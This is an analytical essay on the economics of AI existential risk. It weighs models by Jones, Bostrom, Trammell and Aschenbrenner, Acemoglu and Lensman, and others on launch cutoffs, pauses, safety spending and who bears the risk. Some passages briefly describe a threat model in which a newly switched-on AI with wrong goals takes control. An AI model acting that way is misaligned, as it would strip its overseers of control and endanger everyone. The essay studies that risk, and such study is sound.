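If rejuvenation arrived 15 years after the launch, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 44% to about 26%, with a 3% discount rate. If only half of the people alive ever received the treatment, this cutoff would fall further, to about 15%. Without discounting, the same changes would hardly matter, and the cutoff would stay above 90%, because the gain of more than a thousand years of life would be so large.

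That insensitivity is a weakness of the undiscounted model, because an average can't show whether a gamble is good for most of the people who have to take it. If only one person in ten received the treatment and the other nine still had 40 years left, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff would be 77%. Nine people in ten would then be risking their lives for nothing.

The formula also makes death the worst outcome, because it gives every year of life a positive value. One commenter feared that an AI could leave most people permanently at the mercy of whoever controlled it. Including lives worse than death would lower the cutoffs. But Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher probability of losing control than of extinction. This argument holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

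Ordinary biotechnology might also let people live much longer. Several critics asked why Bostrom didn't estimate the chance that it would slow ageing within a few decades. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay superintelligence, but said progress had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed this up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible.

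By his own numbers, this could matter a lot. If AGI already exists and carries a 50% risk, and people discount at 3% a year, the best pause is 1.3 years at the death rate he assumes for today. If medicine had already cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

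## Models in which growth makes catastrophe less likely

Jones and Bostrom take the danger of AI as given and ask whether the benefits justify it. A separate argument is that growth makes a catastrophe less likely. If so, even people who care only about humanity's survival should want faster growth, at least up to a point.

The main work on this is *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs the investment firm Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft alone (Aschenbrenner, 2019). The latest version concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025).

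### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2024 draft) begin with state risk, the danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, while nuclear weapons exist, a nuclear war could start in any year, even if nobody invents anything new. The risk from each level is its yearly danger multiplied by the number of years the world spends there. The sum across all levels is the cumulative risk, *X*, and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−*X*).

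Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has to pass through three levels before it reaches one that is completely safe.

| Technology level | Danger per year | Risk if each level lasts 40 years | Risk if each level lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 8% | 4% |
| Total | | 32% | 16% |

At the slower speed, humanity has a 73% chance of survival. Doubling the speed raises it to 85%, even though the world reaches the most dangerous level sooner.

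Stopping at the first level would eventually lead to a catastrophe, because the danger would stay at 0.1% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to sending the world back to 1924 again and again, to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs until one went wrong. But a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* argued that stagnation might be better if the danger is low today and very high later on. If the danger stayed at 0.01% a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average.

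The lower total risk is also of little benefit to people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. In the example, the slower world spends those 40 years at the first level and faces a 4% risk. The faster world also passes through the second level and faces a 12% risk. Its total risk doesn't become the lower of the two until year 64. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Barnett counts only people alive today, so he can't simply add this argument for faster growth to his own.

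The speed-up also has to last. Ben Snodin analysed an earlier version of the model in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* and found that a boom followed by a bust raises the total risk, because the world reaches dangerous levels earlier but doesn't leave them any sooner.

### Why richer societies might be safer

Faster technological progress improves the odds of survival only if later levels of technology are safer. The history of weapons gives little reason to expect that, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it because richer people are willing to pay more for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that faster growth makes people richer sooner, so society moves resources into safety sooner (quoted by Tyler Cowen in *Stagnation is the real risk*, Marginal Revolution, 2020).

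They model this with a planner similar to Jones's, who decides what share of their possible consumption, *x*, people may enjoy. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky production. The yearly danger is

*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and *δ̄* is a constant. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly the danger responds to technology and to the share consumed, *x*. If that share stays the same, better technology is more dangerous. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume *β* is larger than *α*, so a society that held total consumption steady and put all gains from better technology into safety would become safer.

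While people are poor, the planner sets *x* at 1 and the danger rises with technology. As people get richer, survival becomes worth more relative to consumption, as in Jones's model. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have proposed the same pattern for pollution.

Humanity can survive indefinitely in this model only if utility curvature (*γ*) is above 1. The annual risk of catastrophe then eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so its sum over all years stays finite. At *γ* = 1, the risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years that have passed, and the sum grows without limit.

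In a simulation with *γ* = 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year, the annual risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% today, peaks in roughly 25 years and then declines over centuries. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner took some inputs from earlier research and chose others to make the curve easy to see.

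Later generations would receive this benefit. A rough calculation with the same inputs suggests that the leap would raise the chance of a catastrophe in the next 40 years by about half a percentage point, because it replaces ten years at today's level of danger with ten years at a higher level.

The prospect of growth can also make the planner more careful now, since a richer future is more worth protecting. Making the planner more patient has a similar effect. Snodin thought persuading people to care more about the future would probably reduce the risk more easily than speeding up growth.

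### When the danger comes from the change itself

Some dangers, called transition risks, arise only when people move to a new level of technology. For instance, a laboratory might create a lethal virus in an experiment that nobody has tried before. If transition risk were the only kind of risk, stopping technological progress would be the safest choice.

For a society that keeps advancing, the effect of speed on the total danger depends on how much it raises the danger per year. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly danger, as in Jones's models, the total stays the same because the danger lasts half as long. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger, the total doubles. This could happen if laboratories worked in parallel and had no time to learn from one another's accidents.

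Advancing faster reduces state risk but may increase transition risk. If it does, total risk is lowest at some intermediate speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes the December 2025 version of the paper on this point. The safest speed is always above zero if there is any state risk, because a society that hardly advances stays at a dangerous level almost forever.

That doesn't mean the safest speed is faster than today's. The table shows two invented worlds in which doubling the pace halves the total state risk and doubles the total transition risk. At today's pace, World A has 4% state risk and 1% transition risk, while World B has 1% state risk and 4% transition risk.

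| Pace of progress | Total risk in World A | Total risk in World B |
|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 8.5% | 4% |
| Today's | 5% | 5% |
| Twice today's | 4% | 8.5% |
| Four times today's | 5% | 16.25% |

Suppose World A is safest at twice today's pace and World B is safest at half today's pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds in both worlds because both speeds are positive, but only World A should speed up.

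Below the safest speed, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Above it, faster growth makes them richer but increases the risk, and the question is again whether the gain is worth it, as in Jones's calculations. Nobody has measured how large the two kinds of risk are, so nobody knows whether the world is growing slower or faster than the safest speed.

In the 2024 draft, faster progress looks safer because the planner responds to it by tightening safety rules. Once those rules are in force, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk even if doubling the pace of progress much more than doubles the yearly risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation exaggerates this effect because it assumes safety measures cover every experiment at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many experiments, but each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment.

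### Does the result apply to AI?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides, "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" is an example of transition risk. This closely matches the catastrophe that many researchers fear, in which a new system turns out to have the wrong goals and takes control soon after its developers switch it on. Most of the danger would come from switching the system on, so doing that sooner wouldn't reduce it.

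AI also brings state risk. Once a system that can help design a virus is widely available, someone might misuse it in any year. An economy that depends on AI could fail long after the transition, as in some scenarios that Growiec and Prettner consider. Developing better defences quickly would help against these dangers. Advanced AI might also reduce older state risks, such as those from natural or engineered pandemics.

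In the simulation, the ten-year leap multiplied humanity's chance of survival by about 1.011. This suggests that if AI produced that leap, the benefit would be cancelled if developing AI sooner added about 1.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction during the transition. Many researchers put the total risk from AI well above 1.1%, but only the risk added by developing it sooner counts here.

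The result is also hard to apply to AI because Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up every technology together, including the ones that protect people. They write that developing risky technologies sooner, without also developing protective ones sooner, doesn't necessarily lower total risk. Their main result therefore doesn't cover a policy that speeds up AI while vaccine factories and disease monitoring advance at their usual pace.

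The timescale is also much longer than in most discussions of AI risk. In the forum thread *Existential risk and economic growth*, a reader of Aschenbrenner's first draft asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. The reader pointed out that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first century of one graph.

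Public arguments for faster AI tend to leave out these limits. In *AI acceleration*, Pethokoukis writes that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 reduces exposure to risk. That is correct if the danger accumulates in the time between steps. But if each step carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just under 10% at either speed, and rushing could make each step more dangerous. Pethokoukis mentions that Jones reached a more cautious conclusion, but not that Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. He ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

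The 2PM post goes further, concluding that people can get past the risk by moving quickly but can't eliminate it by waiting. However, it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that faster growth can increase transition risk.

### Can safety research keep up?

Speeding up AI is much less dangerous if safety research speeds up with it. Suppose AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrived today, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, as in several of Bostrom's examples. If AI arrives in ten years, the risk will be 7%. If faster development brings it in five years but safety research continues at its old pace, the risk will be 11.8%.

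Getting AI five years earlier would therefore add 4.8 percentage points of risk. The simulation sets other existential risks at 0.1% a year, so even if AI ended them all on arrival, getting it earlier would avoid only about 0.5 points. If safety research also went twice as fast, AI would carry a 7% risk on either schedule, and getting it early would be slightly safer.

Snodin discusses one reason to expect safety research to fall behind. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that many people can work at the same time on an unsafe AI more easily than on a safe one, and that extra computing power also helps the unsafe project more. Snodin accepts that if Yudkowsky is right, we can learn little from the growth model, because it does not represent this difference separately.

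Alex Holness-Tofts, who worked with Snodin, gives a reason for more optimism in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*. He says that money for AI safety seems to come from richer people than money for AI development, which ultimately comes from ordinary products and advertising. Growth might therefore increase safety funding faster than development funding. But some safety work depends on the results of earlier work, and more money may not speed it up much. He also suggests studying a case in which researchers can develop a safety technology only after the dangerous technology exists. A pause at the right moment could then help even if growth brought in plenty of money.

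Governments could also try to speed up safety research without speeding up everything else. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI is close, advancing protective technologies even a few years ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable. It also suggests that if people care more about safety as they get richer, rich countries should generally give safety more weight relative to growth.

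### Real governments and the model's planner

The planner acts for the whole world and gives up consumption whenever the extra safety is worth more. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies existential risk, wrote in a comment on *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* that this assumes away nearly all of the problem. Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, since humanity as a whole gains nothing from being able to bomb itself. It would also have invested enough after earlier coronavirus outbreaks to stop COVID-19 early.

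A country that makes the world safer receives only part of the benefit, and it may fear that a rival will overtake it. Getting richer doesn't remove that fear. Two wealthy countries might both race to build a dangerous AI because each would rather accept a risk of extinction than let the other control the technology.

One reply to Shulman was that impatience matters more than poor coordination. If the United States cared as much about foreigners as its own citizens, it might spend around ten times as much on safety. If it cared as much about future generations as the present one, it might spend many orders of magnitude more. Shulman answered that caring about the distant future could make a race worse, because each side would have more to gain from controlling it. He thought a well-informed world government would delay AI over even a 1% chance of catastrophe, for the sake of people already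 alive. If he is right, the main obstacle to delaying AI is the lack of such a government.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks at competition and finds that the danger depends partly on market structure, limited resources and the institutions that shape the balance between speed and safety. Growiec and Prettner accept that risk might rise and then fall as wealth grows, but warn that it might never fall if countries fail to coordinate, or if an AI's values become fixed before people notice the danger.

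Current spending gives some idea of how far governments are from acting like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that $400 billion, spent well over a decade, would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least a twentieth. This is less than 0.1% of the world's consumption over the decade. They also cite an estimate that about $100 million was spent specifically on existential risk in 2020. They think this figure is much too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work on smaller disasters. Still, they note Shulman and Thornley's conclusion that governments do far less than they should, even when future generations get no more weight than usual.

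Imperfect governments can still make the world safer as it gets richer. Rich countries regulate pollution, for example, though often late. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology reduces the total risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth brings. In their example of such a failure, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of how fast technology advances. Fast enough progress then reduces humanity's chance of surviving forever to zero, because safety never catches up, but slow progress leaves some chance.

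They also say their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth reduces risk largely by leading to strict regulation sooner. They give Andreessen's manifesto as an example of the opposition to heavy AI regulation that their paper doesn't support. Someone who wants faster AI with permanently weak rules can't count on growth to reduce risk in this way.

### Thorstad's objection

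The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the belief that humanity is living through a short period of high risk that will end in lasting safety. According to *Summary* (Harris, 2023), Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft the best argument for that belief but had three objections to it.

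In the 2020 draft, the danger depends on how much people produce and consume. Thorstad replied that the most worrying dangers, such as engineered viruses and hostile AI, come from technology, and a society could invent something lethal without consuming more. He also doubted that putting more people to work on safety would always be enough. Protecting the Earth from large asteroids, for example, would require technology to deflect them, which someone could also use to steer one towards the Earth. He added that governments might not choose the best policy.

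Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, though they accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. The model answers the objection about consumption, because the danger now depends directly on the level of technology. The asteroid objection is harder to answer, because the model still assumes that people can always buy enough safety without cutting their consumption.

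Snodin found that the 2020 results depended heavily on a similar assumption. If extra production raised the danger much more strongly than extra safety work lowered it, a catastrophe was inevitable. But in a version Trammell tried with a fixed population, a catastrophe was no longer inevitable if *γ* was high enough. Snodin concluded that the draft should change people's views only a little, though he thought it was a robust finding that richer people should be willing to spend more on protecting their future.

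Several readers of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad had set AI aside. One considered AI the main reason to expect lasting safety, since an AI that shared human goals might protect people from every other danger. Another replied that AI could greatly reduce the risk and still leave humanity far from lasting safety. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century and AI permanently halved it, the expected future would grow from four centuries to nine.

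Nobody knows whether any amount of spending can make superintelligence safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if safety is impossible to buy without giving up consumption, the speed of development makes no difference, because a catastrophe will happen eventually. But the timing would still matter a great deal to people alive today, since slower development might let them live out their lives first.

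## Irreversible loss and the option to wait

A disaster that killed one person in ten would leave about 7.5 billion survivors, who could rebuild and have children. A one-in-ten chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths. Jones's planner treats the two as equally bad because, as he explains in the conclusion of his working paper, each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that a planner who considered extinction worse might set lower risk cutoffs.

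The two are equal in his formula partly because it assumes the population never recovers. Total welfare is proportional to today's population, so if a tenth of people died now, every later generation would be a tenth smaller. Real populations do recover, as Europe's did after the Black Death killed about a third of its people. If a tenth of the world's people died and the population returned steadily to its old level over 50 years, the loss would equal 2.5 years of everyone's wellbeing. If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction would be 100 years, or 40 times as much. With a 1% discount rate, the extinction risk would still be nearly five times as bad.

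In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, multiplies each year's wellbeing by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Consumption falls in a war or a recession and then recovers, but after extinction the survival term stays at 0 forever.

Survivors can also learn. Barnett expects AI to become safer through use, as aircraft and anaesthesia did, but aircraft became safer because investigators could study each crash and engineers could change the next design. That process works for AI failures that people survive. (It doesn't always work well even then. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks gave plenty of warning before COVID-19, and many rich countries still lacked protective equipment.)

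Someone who cares only about their own survival can reasonably accept Jones's symmetry. So can someone with a strict person-affecting view, on which people who are never born lose nothing. Some might even prefer a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies to the certain death of one person in ten, because the certain deaths would cause almost every survivor to lose a friend or relative. But anyone who cares whether there are future generations should reject the symmetry.

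Caring about future generations can lower the cutoffs a lot. Suppose they count for twice as much in total as people alive today, the modest weight Jones tries in his 2025 paper. Suppose also that they would be equally well off whether or not AI arrives now, because a safer version would reach them eventually. Rushing AI would then expose them to the risk of losing everything without benefiting them. With utility curvature (*γ*) of 2, the cutoff for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to about 1.7%, and the cutoff for 10% growth with half the death rate falls from 29% to about 12%.

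### The value of keeping a choice open

Growth that is delayed can usually still happen later. If an AI that raises incomes arrives in 2031 instead of 2030, people lose one year of higher income, but extinction is permanent. When only one of two choices is reversible, waiting for more information can be best even if going ahead looks worthwhile on present evidence. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping the choice open.

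For example, suppose a new AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of giving each person eight more years of life. If people have 40 years left on average, launching now gives an average gain of 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 40 = 5.6 years, which looks worthwhile. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the AI is lethal, launching it only if it was safe would raise the average gain to about 7.5 years. That figure includes a loss of about three weeks per person from waiting, because 0.75% of people would die during the year and miss their extra eight years. A test that caught just 3% of lethal systems would be enough to offset that loss.

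The delay is irreversible for the people who die during it, which is the strongest point in Barnett's favour. Waiting also has no option value if nobody learns anything while waiting, or if nobody can stop the launch after a bad result.

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and it would do more damage the more powerful it had become. In that case, some of the industries that adopted it would be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

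An industry should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss

Here *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly chance that the harm appears if the technology is harmful, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The loss includes all future damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

In their main example, *μ* starts at 20%, the harm from a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. The damage is one to five times the affected industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* would fall to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the best path is to extend adoption to every industry over about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%,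 the best path takes almost 60 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a more productive technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes the technology more powerful, so a disaster would do more damage. It also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it.

By their formula, only the more dangerous industries should wait longer for the faster-growing technology than for the slower-growing one. With the same inputs, the least dangerous industries should adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years and the slower-growing one after about 18. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is always a reason to adopt sooner.

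This supports starting with low-risk uses, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology from the most dangerous industries until it has proved safer. Such a ban would work against an AI that spreads disinformation or gives bad legal advice, but it would do much less against one that could kill everyone from a single data centre, because keeping that AI out of other industries wouldn't protect the people in them. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their equations for damage that an economy survives, and they note that extinction may need different ones.

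### Learning by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that many harms may appear only when people use AI in the real world, in which case slower adoption would also slow learning.

His model has two periods. Suppose that in each period using AI brings a benefit of 1 and a harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, people should adopt the AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption reveals whether the AI is harmful and people can then stop, they should adopt it up to a chance of about 39%, because the first period works as an experiment. If they can't stop, adopting it everywhere at once is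 best only up to about 15%.

Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is convincing for those harms. It could also support using today's AI widely, since non-fatal accidents may show what a more powerful system would do. But it can't justify using a system whose first serious failure might kill everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

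The case for waiting also depends on other people waiting. Quartz reports the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that a rival country might develop less safe AI in the meantime. If so, a country that delays gives up the benefits and still faces the danger, as in several of the failed pauses Bostrom describes.

### What one year of delay costs

If future people count, even a long delay does very little harm compared with extinction, which is why Bostrom put safety ahead of speed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If humanity's future would last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add ten million years in expectation. A century's delay would be worthwhile even if it raised that chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

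Barnett rejects this reasoning and counts only people alive today. On that basis, as calculated earlier, waiting a year for an AI that ended all deaths would break even if the wait cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. But if AI-driven growth only lowered death rates by 10%, the delay would lead to 6.2 million more deaths, and a cut of 0.075 percentage points would be enough to offset them.

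The last column of this table gives the lowest starting risk at which waiting a year would save lives, assuming that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, as in many of Bostrom's examples.

| What AI does to death rates | Lives lost in a year's delay | Cut in risk needed to break even | Lowest risk at which waiting saves lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends all deaths | 62 million | 0.75 points | 7.5% |
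| Halves them | 31 million | 0.37 points | 3.7% |
| Lowers them by 10% | 6.2 million | 0.075 points | 0.75% |
| Lowers them by 1% | 620,000 | 0.0075 points | 0.075% |

If the risk of catastrophe were 5%, for example, a year of safety work would cut it by half a percentage point. That would justify delaying an AI that would halve deaths, but not one that would end them. The lives saved by medical treatments can therefore be a serious reason to hurry, if AI would deliver the treatments that quickly.

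The wealth channel provides a much weaker one. By the earlier estimate, incomes in the United States would have to triple to prevent about 11% of deaths, so even the 10% row would require an extraordinary boom. The required cut in risk is smaller still if we count years of life. If each prevented death added ten years and extinction took 40 years from everyone, a cut of about 0.02 percentage points would be enough.

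Waiting would also delay gains in consumption. With *γ* = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, an average American who missed a year of tripled consumption would lose as much wellbeing as someone who died about 40 days early. Avoiding a 0.28-percentage-point risk of death would be worth about the same to them. An advocate of faster AI could fairly use this higher figure, but it measures how much people would enjoy the extra consumption, so it can't support the claim that growth saves lives.

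### Adding pauses to Jones's model

Jones notes that his working paper leaves out delay and safety spending. Houlden's forum post, *The AI Dilemma*, adds a pause before people switch on the AI. During the pause, the economy grows by 2% a year and safety research lowers the AI's yearly risk, which starts at 1%. If that risk falls by 10% a year, it is 0.6% after a five-year pause and 0.27% after 13 years.

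Houlden originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either *γ* or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had selected pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was also best in other cases.

A new calculation uses Houlden's set-up with 30% growth from AI, *γ* = 2, a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year. The best pause is then about 14 years, although ten years is almost as good. Compared with never using the AI, using it at once would raise expected welfare by about 1.2%, and using it after the best pause would raise it by about 2.2%.

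AI doesn't prevent any deaths in this model, so the only cost of waiting is lost income. Including medical benefits would shorten the best pause. Houlden also cautions that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research at the same time.

### Paying for safety

People could also keep developing AI without a pause and spend much more on making it safe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares this spending with the response to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large.

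In his model, people divide their income between consumption, *c*, and safety, *x*. More spending on safety lowers the risk of extinction, *δ*(*x*). They should keep spending until

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

The left side is the wellbeing they give up by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the rest of their lives. Jones rearranges this as

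*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × value of remaining life

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, and *η* is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending. Remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, because US policymakers value a life at $10 million and average consumption is about $56,000 (up from the $40,000 in Jones's earlier paper). If the risk is 1% and *η* is only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP on safety.

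Jones's main estimate is far higher. He assumes that money could remove half of a 1% risk over ten years, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best share to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9%. If future generations counted for twice as much as present people, it would be 29.5%.

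Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, counting only people alive today. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other main assumptions unchanged, his formula gives zero whenever the risk is below about 0.25%. So someone who shares Barnett's view that the risk is very low could consistently oppose this spending.

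The weakest input is the effect of spending, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. If spending suddenly rose to trillions of dollars, there would soon be too few trained researchers to use it. The 15.8% is therefore not a realistic budget, but the case for spending far more than governments do now doesn't depend on that figure.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion and cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

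That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays at the start, the benefit comes ten years later, and the discount rate is 7%. Under these assumptions, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

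Their figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, which they defend by asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. This seems a low bar for the whole package. But most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the result provides little evidence about the best budget for AI.

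Shulman and Thornley also explain why they don't rely on Bostrom's argument about future generations. If preventing extinction mattered as much as that argument implies, governments would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends more spending only while the benefits justify it.

The economist Justin Wolfers makes a similar case for a general audience. *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers, 2026) recalls his comparison of AI safety with airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save roughly 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion. But engineers know how well airbags work from many thousands of crashes, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI safety research. Some safety measures might also make AI less useful, whereas airbags don't slow a car down.

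In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) considers the objection that safety rules could ruin companies' investments in AI. He replies that Americans should be more willing to accept that loss, since the investment amounts to only a year or two of economic growth. His point is sound, because a failed investment is a recoverable loss. But a delay would also postpone future medical benefits, which are much harder to dismiss than the money already invested.

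### Valuing a very large risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from choices about small risks of death, often around one in 10,000, which people would pay about $1,000 to avoid. If what they would pay rose in proportion to the risk, they would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, but most people don't have that much. They might also refuse to take a 10% risk even if offered far more than $1 million.

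The next table compares the simple multiplication with what an average American would choose if *γ* = 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. All changes in consumption are permanent.

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most they would give up to avoid it | Extra consumption they would need to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
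| 15% | 90% | 47% | No amount is enough |

At 1%, the three figures are nearly equal, so the VSL works reasonably well for the modest risks that Shulman and Thornley want to reduce. At 10%, it greatly overstates what people could pay for protection and greatly understates the compensation they would need. The last column is the relevant one for an argument that the wealth from AI would compensate people for the danger.

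Jones's 2025 model accounts for the fact that giving up consumption becomes more painful the more of it people give up. The full model suggests spending 15.8% of GDP on safety, compared with 40% under his simplified formula, which ignores this effect.

The same problem arises when several catastrophes threaten at once. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe that looks worth preventing when considered alone. If seven dangers each seemed to justify spending 15% of GDP, preventing them all would take 105% of GDP. Each payment also makes people poorer, which makes the next one harder to bear. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, Martin and Pindyck also found that disasters can do much more harm than their average effect on consumption suggests, especially when the calculation includes lost lives. Their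 work therefore supports large spending on prevention, but from a single budget for all the dangers.

Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" concerns uncertainty about how bad a disaster could be. If the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, which economists call a fat tail, those outcomes can dominate the expected loss. Under some common assumptions the expected loss becomes infinite, which seems to imply that people should give up almost everything to avoid the disaster. In a talk, Jones (2023) compared the risks of AI to those of climate change because both have fat tails.

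The infinite result doesn't apply to Jones's models. It requires wellbeing to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, whereas Jones counts extinction as zero wellbeing, a large but finite loss. Weitzman's more useful lesson is that an average can depend mostly on its most extreme possibilities. If the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the probability to use in calculating expected deaths is about 5%, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% case.

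Fat tails don't always favour caution, however. A small chance of living for another thousand years can dominate a calculation that doesn't discount the future, just as a small chance of extinction can. With *γ* above 1, though, even infinite wealth adds only limited wellbeing, so a small chance of an enormous boom can't outweigh a substantial risk of extinction.

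## Who gains and who bears the risk

If AI killed everyone, farmers in Malawi would die along with the shareholders of AI companies, but the benefits of AI-driven growth are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Extra income tends to go first to the owners of the companies, chips and data centres, and to the countries where those businesses are, although the same money would prevent far more deaths among the poor. In a model that averages over everyone alive, a gamble can therefore come out as worthwhile even if most people would gain little from it.

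### How AI's benefits are spreading

Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used AI tools in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South (*Global AI Adoption in 2025*, 2026). By early 2026 the shares had risen to 27.5% and 15.4% (Microsoft, 2026), widening the gap from 10.6 percentage points to 12.1. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap widens sharply in countries where GDP per person is below $20,000. Nearly four billion people still lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection.

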